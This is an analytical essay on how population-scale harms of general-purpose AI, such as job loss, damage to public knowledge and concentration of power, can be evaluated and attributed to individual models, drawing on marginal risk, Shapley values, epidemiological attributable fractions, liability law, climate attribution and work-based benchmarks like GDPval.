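# Population-scale harms of general-purpose AI: what can be evaluated and attributed one model at a time

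## Population-scale harm and the dispute over testing single models

A general-purpose AI model is one that people can use for many different tasks, such as drafting text, writing software and answering questions. Developers test these models before release, mostly by giving them questions or tasks and scoring the output. However, some of the harms that people fear from these models would not show in any single output. These population-scale harms are visible mainly in totals for a whole society or market, such as the number of people in work or the accuracy of what the public believes, and they often consist of effects too small to notice in one person. (The EU's AI Act has its own legal definition of a related term, "systemic risk".) Researchers disagree about how far anyone can evaluate such harms by studying one model at a time, and it is equally unclear whether anyone can attribute a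 share of a measured harm to one model.

An AI system is a product or service that combines one or more models with an interface, tools such as web search, filters that block certain content, and standing instructions. The same model can run in a tutoring app, a bank's customer-service chat and a programmer's editor, and behave differently in each. The population is everyone affected by the use of these systems, including people who never use them, such as a translator who loses work to AI. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) uses typical definitions, in which a harm is an outcome that badly affects people and their interests, and a risk is the magnitude and likelihood of harm. Because a harm is an outcome, a test before release can address only risk.

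Job loss is the most familiar population-scale harm. A dismissed worker can see the damage, but nobody can tell from that one case whether AI has lowered employment overall, since the firm may have cut its prices and grown, or other firms may have hired. Harm to public knowledge includes the spread of false beliefs, a loss of trust in reliable sources, and the decay of shared reference works such as Wikipedia. Concentration of power means that a few companies or governments gain control over things everyone else depends on, which could happen even if every user received only accurate and useful answers.

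### The two frameworks of 2023

Safety engineers faced a similar problem long before. In industries that handled hazardous materials, they used to assess how each component of a process could fail and treat the sum of these assessments as the safety of the whole. The engineer Nancy Leveson argued that this does not work where software and people interact freely, because the interactions themselves can cause accidents. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) draws the same conclusion for AI, that safety is an emergent property of the whole system and people have to control it at that level.

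In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended this reasoning to models that generate text, images, audio or video. They use "AI system" to mean roughly a trained model with its filters, before it goes into a product. They divide evaluation into three layers, each of which adds context. The capability layer covers the model and its technical parts, such as its training data and outputs. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use it. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

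The paper uses misinformation as its worked example. At the capability layer, evaluators measure how often a model produces false statements. They can check its output against a reference such as Wikipedia, or use a benchmark such as TruthfulQA, which tests how often a model repeats falsehoods it learned from human writing. A high error rate does not by itself amount to harm. A generated video of a cat scuba diving is false but will deceive hardly anyone, whereas a plausible false statement about a medicine may. At the human interaction layer, evaluators therefore test whether people believe the output, which depends on who they are, where they come across it and whether the product labels it as synthetic. Experimenters can show people real and generated material and record whether they can tell the two apart, or whether their opinions change. The labels also need testing, since marking some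 items as fake can make people more likely to believe the unmarked ones.

At the systemic layer, researchers would measure, for example, trust in the news media or the share of false synthetic material in what the public reads. Neither can be inferred from a model's error rate, because a country with strong fact-checking organisations may withstand an amount of false text that would do serious damage elsewhere. Weidinger and colleagues accept that forecasts can anticipate societal harm, but hold that researchers can measure it only after deployment, because the effects require wide adoption and time.

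In their scheme, model developers have the main responsibility for evaluating the capability layer, the companies that build applications are best placed to evaluate the human interaction layer, and governments and other outside bodies are often best placed to evaluate the systemic layer. This division is sensible but awkward, because the companies hold the usage records that an outside body would want for a study of systemic effects.

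A few months earlier, Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) had proposed a simpler division in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*. They convened thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government, and sorted the social impacts of generative AI by where each can be evaluated. Seven categories can be evaluated in the base system, meaning a model and its components with no predetermined application: bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, uneven performance across groups, privacy, financial cost, environmental cost, and the labour of the people who prepare data and moderate content. Another five can be evaluated in people and society: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment.

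Employment, public knowledge and concentrated power all fall on the society side. The labour market comes under labour and creativity, trust in media and information comes under trustworthiness, and concentration of authority has its own heading. In a later summary with the same title, Gohar and Talat (2025), who co-wrote the original, explain that nobody can measure these impacts in isolation because they arise from the interaction of society with AI systems.

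The line is less strict than the two lists suggest, because environmental harm appears on both sides. It is a society-wide harm, but a single model's share of it is, in principle, easy to find. Metering the electricity each model uses would give both the total and each model's share, though the damage from a data centre also depends on the local grid and water supply. Job losses can't be metered this way, because nothing in the running of a model corresponds to an employer's decision not to fill a post.

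In practice, evaluation has mostly stayed on the base side. According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), most safety evaluations still test isolated answers to isolated prompts, without regard to the user or the setting. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored how much detail developers and outsiders publish about each of the seven base categories, from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to interpret the result). It covered 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources published after release. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Part of the gap probably comes from the sampling, because the researchers searched for outside studies of each kind of impact, while a developer's report scored zero on any kind that it left out. The study's scope matters more for population-scale harm than its scores do. It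 was limited to what developers control and can often assess without knowing the application, so it did not cover the labour market or concentrated authority.

### "AI safety is not a model property"

In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, safety questions cannot be asked or answered about a model alone, because the answers depend on the context of use.

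Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. Such an email might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link, as a colleague's email might. The harmful content is in the linked page or the attachment, and a person who asks a model to write the email need not supply either, so the model has no information that separates the phishing request from an honest one. To make the model refuse every phishing request, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails, which would also block marketing and much ordinary correspondence. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work whether a human or a model wrote the message. They also want evaluators to judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds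 to that from existing tools.

The same reasoning applies to disinformation, which is closely related to the harm to public knowledge. Even a model that never stated a falsehood could help a propagandist, who could have it summarise real news stories accurately and then add misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading content on social media had fifty times the impact of false content. If that is even roughly right, a model could get a perfect score for factual accuracy and still do considerable damage.

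The essay is mainly about misuse, including misuse that looks harmless, such as students cheating on homework. It says its argument applies less strongly to many other failures, such as bias and accidents, and it does not call testing models useless. It also allows exceptions within misuse. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense for the model to refuse to produce them. Memorised copyrighted text is another such case.

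Narayanan and Kapoor's essay first listed intimate images made without consent as an exception. They later withdrew the example because a model cannot tell whether the person in the image has consented. Yet many developers make their models refuse all nude images, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider that a worthwhile trade. The argument against safeguards in the model therefore needs two premises: that the model lacks the context, and that refusing the whole class of requests gives up too much. For nude images only the first premise holds, so a safeguard in the model is reasonable. The first premise also has limits. When a model works as an agent and carries out an entire attack, from the email to the page behind the link, it processes the malicious part too.

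Cullen O'Keefe, who writes a newsletter on AI and law, replied on 2 May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. It argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the deployment setting, and that choosing the best place takes judgement, so blanket statements against either are unhelpful. *AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar distinction between failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal and weaknesses in the software, permissions and oversight around it.

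The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest. O'Keefe is also answering a somewhat different question, which is where to intervene, and the result of an intervention may not be measurable in the same place. A developer might train a model to admit uncertainty more often, and public knowledge might improve as a result, but no test of that model alone could establish that it had.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the belief in safety as a model property has lasted because it is convenient. If it were true, a company would be liable only when its model broke a safety guarantee. Without that belief, someone has to attribute harms, which means assigning all or part of an outcome to a particular cause. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the burden that harmful use places on society, but they see no legal tool that would enforce it.

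Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024) raised a more basic objection in *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*. They argue that evaluating a social harm requires an account of how it arises between a technology, people and social structures, and that the lists of impacts evaluators rely on rarely make one explicit. *Troubling Taxonomies* discusses several such lists, including that of Solaiman and colleagues. The heading "economy and labour market", for instance, does not specify how a model's ability to write advertising copy would lead to fewer jobs. Without such an account, evaluators tend to test for whatever they can detect in the model considered apart from its use.

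A list also encourages people to compare things that have no common scale. A developer who wants equal performance in every language will collect more data from Indigenous languages. But some Māori and Aboriginal Australian communities put control over their cultural knowledge ahead of access to the technology, and a better benchmark would not resolve that conflict.

Berman and colleagues conclude that governance and monitoring, led by governments or by the people affected, should come before attempts at prediction. Their diagnosis seems right, and it also applies to the three layers, which show where to look for a harm without identifying its causes. Their remedy is less convincing as it stands, because they leave out practical recommendations and whoever monitors a deployment still has to decide what to count and what to compare it with.

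### Why a model test can miss a harm

The phishing argument does not carry over directly to population-scale harm. An evaluator who knew the sender's purpose could tell whether an email is phishing, but could not tell from one user's purpose whether AI is reducing employment. Missing context is only one of at least three reasons a model test may fail to detect a harm, and each calls for a different remedy.

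Harms that depend on context need to be tested in context. The same rate of factual error matters more in an app that delivers news than in a tool for writing fiction. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares testing in context to the assessment of self-driving vehicles for particular roads, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety, and calls testing a model apart from any application "upstream" safety. Downstream testing is harder for a general-purpose model because it can be used in so many contexts. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that evaluators invent plausible uses and start with the most dangerous, but acknowledge that this cannot replace studying real uses.

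Other harms appear only when many people use the same system. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all choose the same unsafe action, which does more harm than one bad driver. Similarly, a job applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's screening model can apply elsewhere, unless every other employer uses the same model. The model's error rate is identical in both situations. Another such harm is that writing and ideas grow more alike across a society. Recruiting more test subjects does not help detect these harms if each subject uses the model separately, because the effect on each person depends on how many others use it. Conversely, an effect found in a small trial may disappear once the model is widely adopted.

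Harms of this sort may be hard for any one person to notice. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) built a list of AI harms from users' descriptions on social media, starting from some 43,000 merged concepts. The list covered all but a few entries in an established expert taxonomy, and the centralisation of power was among those it did not cover.

A harm can also consist of individual effects that are too small to detect. If a chatbot gave one regular user in a thousand a lasting false belief about vaccines, a trial with 500 users would have about a 61 per cent chance of including no such user (0.999 to the power of 500). If it included one or two, researchers could not distinguish them from people who would have held the belief anyway. Among 500 million users, the same rate would affect 500,000 people. As a rule of thumb, a trial that compares two equal groups needs about 16/*d*² people in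 each, where *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations. That is 64 people per group for an effect of 0.5 and 40,000 for an effect of 0.02. Weidinger and colleagues mention the link between social media and eating disorders among teenagers, which people suspected long before researchers had evidence for it.

The small size of the effects is still the easiest of these obstacles to overcome. In principle, a large enough trial of one model would reveal a small effect, and the evaluator could multiply it by the number of users if the users do not affect one another. That condition fails for employment and concentrated power, because firms compete and markets adjust. It holds only partly for public knowledge. A false belief that one person takes from a chatbot is an individual effect, but trust in the press also depends on what everyone else reads and believes.

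### The families of method

Researchers study these harms with four kinds of methods. Model-level evaluation tests one model, or people using it, usually before release. Deployment monitoring systematically studies how people use a released model, mostly from the provider's records. Incident databases collect reported events in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Ecological measurement records outcomes in whole populations or environments and relates them to AI use at the level of groups, such as regions or occupations.

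## Choosing the comparison: without the model, or with a different version of it

Whichever of these methods researchers use, their estimate of how much harm a model did depends on the comparison they choose. Harm is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise (the counterfactual). For one model among several, at least four comparisons are reasonable, and they can give figures that differ by a factor of ten or more for the same model in the same market.

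### Four comparisons in a market of three models

Suppose 100 million people use general-purpose models, one model each: 50 million use model A, 30 million use B and 20 million use C. Using any of the three raises a person's chance of some bad outcome, such as a lasting false belief about a medicine, by 0.2 percentage points, which makes 200,000 extra cases in total. If a provider withdraws its model, 90 per cent of its users switch to one of the others and the rest stop using AI. Suppose also that users do not affect one another, although this would not be a reasonable assumption for effects on employment.

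The effect of the whole technology is 200,000 cases, the difference between this world and one with no general-purpose models. Anyone judging how serious the problem is needs this figure, but it doesn't show how many cases are attributable to each of A, B and C.

The removal effect is the change in total harm if a provider withdrew one model and its users were free to switch. If A were withdrawn, 45 million of its users would switch to B or C and face the same risk. The other 5 million would give up AI and avoid it, so there would be 10,000 fewer cases. The removal effect of B is 6,000 and that of C is 4,000, so each of the three providers could truthfully say that withdrawing its model would hardly reduce the harm. The three effects add up to 20,000, which leaves 90 per cent of the harm not assigned to any provider.

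Allotting shares by rule avoids this gap, because the rule divides the total. If the rule is market share, A gets 100,000 cases, B 60,000 and C 40,000. A more elaborate rule is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint venture among its partners. The calculation starts by supposing that the models enter the market one at a time and counting the cases each adds on arrival. If A arrives first, it attracts its own 50 million users and 90 per cent of the people who would have preferred B or C, for a total of 95 million people and 190,000 cases. If A arrives second or third, most of its eventual users already have another model, and it adds only the 10,000 cases among people who would otherwise have gone without.

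A's Shapley value is the average amount A adds across every possible order of arrival. A adds 190,000 in the third of orders where it comes first and 10,000 in the rest, so its value is (190,000 + 10,000 + 10,000)/3 = 70,000. The same calculation gives (186,000 + 6,000 + 6,000)/3 = 66,000 for B and (184,000 + 4,000 + 4,000)/3 = 64,000 for C.

These shares add up to the total, and two models that contribute identically get equal shares. However, C's share is almost as large as A's, though C has only two-fifths as many users, because either model alone could have caused nearly all the harm. The shares also depend on what counts as one model. If B's provider divided its users equally between two models, and people switched as before, A's share would fall from 70,000 to 55,000 although nothing about A had changed. A's share also does not predict the effect of withdrawing A, which would not prevent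 70,000 cases.

The version effect is the change in total harm if one model behaved differently while its users stayed with it. If A's provider halved the extra risk per user, from 0.2 to 0.1 percentage points, it would prevent 50,000 cases, five times as many as it would by withdrawing A.

| Model | Users | Share by market | Shapley value | Removal effect | Version effect of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
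| A | 50 million | 100,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| B | 30 million | 60,000 | 66,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| C | 20 million | 40,000 | 64,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 100 million | 200,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |

A small removal effect is therefore compatible with a large version effect. If *n* people use a model that adds a risk *h* to each, and a proportion *s* of them would switch to models that add a risk *k*, the removal effect is *n*(*h* − *sk*), which is close to zero when nearly everyone would switch to something equally harmful. The version effect is *n*(*h* − *g*), where *g* is the risk that the altered model adds, and it does not depend on switching. A provider who argues that people would use another product may be right about the removal effect, but this does not address whether the provider could have released a less harmful model.

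The version effect has its own weakness, because it depends on which alternative version someone chooses. A perfectly harmless A would prevent 100,000 cases, but perhaps nobody knows how to build it. The comparison is most useful when the alternative is real, such as the previous release or a version with a safeguard that the developer tested but left out. Researchers have been able to make such comparisons for some updates. The assumption that users stay also needs checking. If a fifth of A's users disliked the safer version and moved to B or C, the number of cases prevented would fall from 50,000 to 40,000.

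### Marginal risk and the problem of many similar models

The best-known comparison in AI policy is marginal risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommended in *AI safety is not a model property*. The idea comes from the debate on open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies it to intentional misuse and compares open models with closed ones and with older technology such as web search.

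Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and who might carry it out, establishes how large the risk is without open models, and determines what defences exist. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

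They also applied the framework to two threats. In early 2024, they judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. Models have become far better at such work since. They judged the marginal risk from nonconsensual sexual images to be considerable. Photoshop could already produce such images, but an open model adapted to a particular person lets someone with no skill make them easily, and users can remove the model's safeguards.

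The method is useful because it stops evaluators from blaming a model for information that is already on Wikipedia. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with what is already available. Kapoor and colleagues note that the method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot deal with risks that nobody has thought of.

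A great deal depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, for example the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" one that includes the riskiest models already available, and reports that developers are inconsistent about which they use. In the example, A adds 190,000 cases to a world without other models and 10,000 to a world with B and C. Both figures are correct, and a provider that publishes only the smaller one has not misstated anything. (The EU's code of practice has its own rule for comparing a new model with a reference model.)

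For some kinds of misuse, the smaller figure is the useful one. A terrorist who needs help with a weapon needs only one capable model, so if one is already on the internet, a second may add little. This holds only if the terrorist knows about the existing model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using the two together (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*).

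Harms that grow with the number of users are different. Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that a company that relaxes its safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones newly exposes its own users to bad health advice. Suppose that A already had the safer version, at 0.1 percentage points, while B and C remained at 0.2. The total would be 150,000 cases. If A's provider then dropped its safeguards because its rivals had none, it would add 50,000 cases, and the rivals' behaviour would not reduce that number.

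Some companies include this reasoning in their policies. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. They remark that a regulator would be unlikely to let an airline lower its standards because another airline had killed more passengers.

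The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the company's marginal contribution is small. If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead while the risk across the industry is high, it must also publish what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors. The policy covers catastrophic risks, so it does not apply to ordinary job losses or a gradual decline in public knowledge, but evaluators of those harms should also report both absolute and marginal figures.

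The industry's frameworks are otherwise a poor fit for such harms. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), such frameworks are especially valuable where a model creates heightened marginal risk and does more than offer a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. If a dozen similar models cause the same harm equally, none of them meets that test, however large the harm is. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends lighter measures for open models well below the frontier. That makes sense for an attack that only the best models can assist, but a mediocre model with 50 million users could do more damage to public knowledge than an excellent one with few users.

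Small increases in risk can also accumulate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against deciding whether to release open weights by comparing a model with earlier open models, because nobody can recall open models once they are released. If each year's models raised the risk by 0.02 percentage points over the previous year's, each comparison would show 20,000 additional cases among 100 million users, but the total increase after ten years would be 200,000.

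The blog post *marginal risk is bs* seems right that the practice normalises a policy under which everyone's separate decisions together produce an unacceptable total risk. The post also suggests that, naively, the marginal risk from one of three to ten leading developers should be only three to ten times lower than the total, but this does not hold where users can switch models. In the three-model example, A's removal effect is 20 times smaller than the total and C's is 50 times smaller.

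### Attributable fractions

Epidemiologists have long attributed shares of a disease to its causes, usually with the population attributable fraction, the proportion of all cases that would not have occurred without an exposure. Levin's formula gives this fraction as *p*(RR − 1)/(1 + *p*(RR − 1)), where *p* is the proportion of people exposed and RR is the relative risk, which is the risk for exposed people divided by the risk for everyone else.

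Suppose that the 100 million users live in a country of 200 million, and that 1 per cent of non-users have the bad outcome. The users' risk is then 1.2 per cent and the relative risk is 1.2. The fraction is 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. It expresses the effect of the whole technology as a share of all cases, 200,000 of 2.2 million.

A more general measure, the potential impact fraction, compares present exposure with any alternative pattern of exposure. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* uses it for smoking in Canada. For A, the fraction would be about 2.3 per cent if A's users had the safer version instead, and under 0.5 per cent if A disappeared and most of them switched. The formula works for either comparison, but the analyst has to add the switching separately because the standard definition assumes everything else stays the same.

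Fractions for different causes can sum to more than one. Some heart disease results from smoking, inactivity and poor diet together, and if removing any one of them would have prevented a case, that case counts in full towards each. If two causes were both necessary for every case, each would have a fraction of 100 per cent. Competing models produce the opposite error. Because one can replace another, the effects of removing each one sum to far less than the harm. But if a propagandist needed one model to write a false story and another to illustrate it, and had no substitute for either, removing either would prevent the whole harm, and the fractions would again sum to more than one.

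Sometimes the sum is wrong because each fraction is calculated separately. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example with two exposures that never occur in the same person. One affects 20 per cent of the population and doubles the risk of cancer, and the other affects 30 per cent and triples it. Levin's formula gives 0.167 and 0.375 when applied to each separately, a sum of 0.542, but the fraction for both together is about 0.44. The sum is too high because each separate calculation assumes that everyone without that exposure is at the baseline risk. Comparing A's users with "everyone else" would be a similar mistake, since a third of everyone else uses B or C.

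*Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) proposes dividing the total fraction among causes according to their order. This is reasonable if one cause leads to another, as when poverty leads to smoking. For models, the obvious order is by release date, which would assign 190,000 of the 200,000 cases to A if A came first. The Shapley value avoids choosing an order by averaging over all possible orders.

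None of these fractions shows whether an exposure caused a particular person's outcome. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, note that people have interpreted the fraction as the likelihood that an exposure caused a given claimant's illness. This can be wrong, because an exposure may contribute to an illness, or bring it on sooner, in someone who would have had it anyway. Some 600,000 of A's users have the bad outcome, and 100,000 of them would not otherwise have had it, so even if one accepts the interpretation, the chance that A was responsible is only one in six for any one of the 600,000. A court that requires causation to be more likely than not would reject every claim, including those of the 100,000 people A harmed.

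### Geoffrey Rose and exposures that everyone shares

*Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*, a 1984 lecture by the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, explains why comparing individuals can miss a cause entirely. Rose distinguished the causes of cases, which explain why one person falls ill and another does not, from the causes of incidence, which explain how common a disease is in a population. If everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, lung cancer would look like a genetic disease, because studies that compare members of a uniformly exposed population cannot detect the effect of the exposure and will find only markers of susceptibility.

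In the three-model example, too, a researcher who compared A's users with B's would find no difference in risk, because both models raise it by 0.2 percentage points, and might conclude that A was harmless. The researcher needs to compare A's users with people who use no model, or with figures from before the models existed. Both comparisons become less useful as adoption spreads and society changes in other ways. If every large employer screened applications with similar models, comparing applicants might show that people with gaps in their careers did badly, but not whether AI had made it harder for everyone to find work.

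Rose also distinguished protecting the people most at risk from controlling the causes of incidence across the whole population. Improving a widely used model is an example of the second approach. The improvement lowers the risk to each user of A by a tenth of a percentage point, which no user would notice, but it prevents 50,000 cases.

### Liability without a single culprit

In tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, the usual test of causation is whether the claimant would have suffered the injury "but for" the defendant's actions. For an AI provider, the comparison is with a world without the model if the claimant objects to its release, or with a safer version if the claimant objects only to a missing safeguard. The claimant has a much better case with the second comparison when users could easily have switched to another model.

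The "but for" test fails when several defendants together did more than enough to cause the harm. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mining company can say that the worker would have fallen ill without its mine. Some jurisdictions abandon the test in such cases and hold every company liable. The case of the three models is slightly different, because B had no part in what happened to A's users and would have harmed them only if A had been gone.

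Judith Sindell developed cancer because her mother, while pregnant, had taken diethylstilbestrol (DES), a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Many companies had made DES, and Sindell could not establish whose pills her mother had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California held that manufacturers in such cases could be liable in proportion to their share of the market. This doctrine, market-share liability, exists only in the United States.

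Dividing harm by market share suits DES better than AI. Different companies sold the same compound, so a company's share of sales was a fair estimate of its share of the injuries. AI models can differ in how much risk they add, and a total hides this. Suppose that A adds only 0.1 percentage points of risk and the other two add 0.3. There are still 200,000 extra cases, and dividing them by market share still assigns 100,000 to A, but only 50,000 occur among its users. Withdrawing A would now add 85,000 cases, because most of its users would move to a model that adds more risk.

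It is also unclear how to define a model's share of the AI market. A model might have half the users and a fifth of the messages, and many people use several models. Moreover, each DES claimant had been injured by a particular company's pills, even if nobody knew which company's. But when a translator loses work because AI has lowered the price of translation everywhere, there may be no particular model that caused the loss.

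### Climate damage from single companies

Climate scientists have gone furthest in assigning a share of a global harm to individual companies. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimated the economic losses that 111 fossil fuel producers caused through extreme heat between 1991 and 2020. They simulated the climate with all emissions, then again without those of one company, a method called leave-one-out. They used the difference in global temperature to estimate how much hotter the five hottest days of the year had become in each region, and then how much income the region had lost.

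They attributed about 0.025 °C of warming in 2020 and $1.98 trillion in heat losses (90 per cent range $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion) to Chevron. Losses attributed to all 111 producers were $28 trillion. Losses rise almost in proportion to emissions, by about $834 billion for each additional percentage point of global emissions since 1850, so in this case the companies' separate shares nearly add up to the total.

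Callahan and Mankin remove Chevron's emissions but hold changes in the global oil trade constant, so no other company sells oil to Chevron's customers. Their result is therefore not a removal effect in the sense used here. The same procedure applied to the three models would remove the extra cases among A's users without letting any of those users switch to another model, and would give 100,000 where the removal effect is 10,000. This is a legitimate way to estimate how much damage a company's product did, but it does not show how much cooler the world would be if the company had never existed.

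Some of the choices are not scientific, such as the year from which to count emissions. For a company responsible for 5 per cent of emissions, the losses are $4.2 trillion counting from 1850 and $2.5 trillion counting from 1990, around when scientists reached a consensus on climate change. Callahan and Mankin leave that choice to lawyers and courts. They count emissions from the fuel that customers burn, and they do not subtract the benefits of the energy. An evaluator of AI would also have to decide whether to count harms from what users do with a model, and whether to count harms from before its provider knew of them.

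The climate calculation also depends on production records that go back more than a century and on the physical fact that a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it. There is no comparable unit for a model's effect on employment or public knowledge. Even with these advantages, only a small fraction of climate lawsuits had succeeded anywhere by May 2025, and none of those had led to liability damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025).

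## Testing before release: the model alone and with people

Before release, a developer can begin to estimate a version effect, meaning what changes when a new version of a model replaces the old one. It can give both versions the same tasks, or randomly assign volunteers to use one or the other, and compare the results. The comparison shows what the new version causes in the test, but whether it changes employment or public knowledge depends on what many other people then do.

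### From a test result to a social outcome

The chain from a model to a social outcome has roughly five links, and the developer's view gets worse along it.

| Link | Employment | Public beliefs | What the developer can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model completes a task to an acceptable standard | The model changes someone's mind in a conversation | Nearly everything, before release |
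| Adoption | Employers use it for that task | People discuss the subject with it | Use of its own model, after release |
| Direct effect | A team finishes more work, or the same work sooner | The new belief lasts and affects what the person does | Little, unless customers or users agree to a study |
| Substitution | The employer hires fewer people | The person reads or asks other sources less | Almost nothing |
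| Adjustment | Prices, customers, rivals and displaced workers respond | Opponents, journalists and friends respond | Nothing directly |

The same model, with the same test scores and used by firms in the same way, can raise or lower employment depending on how much demand responds to price. Suppose a model raises output per worker in some occupation by 20 per cent, labour is the only cost, and employers pass the whole saving on to customers. The number of workers needed then changes by a factor of 1.2^(*ε* − 1), where *ε* is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If *ε* is 0.5, employment falls by about 9 per cent. If it is 1.5, employment rises by nearly 10 per cent.

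### Tests built from paid work

The best-known tests of the first link for employment use tasks that people do for money. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) argue in *GDPval* that capability tests provide earlier and "more directly attributable" evidence than data on adoption and economic growth, which arrive late because technologies can take years or decades to spread, as electricity did. That is true, but these tests only show what a model is able to do, and an ability has no effect on employment until someone uses it.

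Patwardhan and colleagues, at OpenAI, started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP. Within each sector they took the occupations with the largest total pay, provided that at least 60 per cent of the occupation's tasks were digital. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had produced. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quotation from a price list. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

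For a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled work from a model and a human expert, then chose the better one or called a tie. In October 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* later reported win-or-tie rates of 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, 80.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

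All of these models now have successors. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, ran GDPval tasks on GPT-6 Astra in September and counted 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, that Artificial Analysis's version of the test ranks models against one another and leaves out the human work, so it does not produce a comparable percentage.

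The grading was careful, but two human experts agreed only about 71 per cent of the time. The comparison was also not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A better prompt, which told GPT-5 to check its files and their layout, helped to raise its win rate by about five percentage points with no change to the model. The score therefore partly measures the wider AI system, including the instructions and tools around the model.

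A model with a win rate of 85 per cent saves less than 85 per cent of an expert's time, because the expert has to check its work. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who tries the model, checks the result and does the task alone if the result isn't good enough. Excluding the model's running time, this takes *R* + (1 − *w*)*H* hours on average, where *R* is the time for checking, *w* the model's success rate and *H* the time the expert would need without the model. If *w* is 0.85 and *H* is seven hours, an hour of checking gives a total of about two hours, a saving of 71 per cent. With five hours of checking, the saving is 14 per cent. Both figures assume that the expert notices every failure.

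The other main test, the *Remote Labor Index*, works from the bottom up, starting with finished projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, collected 240 of them, mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the product the freelancer delivered, such as a floor plan, an animated advertisement or a data visualisation. The projects took a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9, and half of them cost $200 or less.

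Three evaluators compare each piece of AI work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The share that passes is the automation rate. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5 per cent. It would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. That is 1.2 per cent, which is lower than its automation rate because the projects it completed were cheaper than average.

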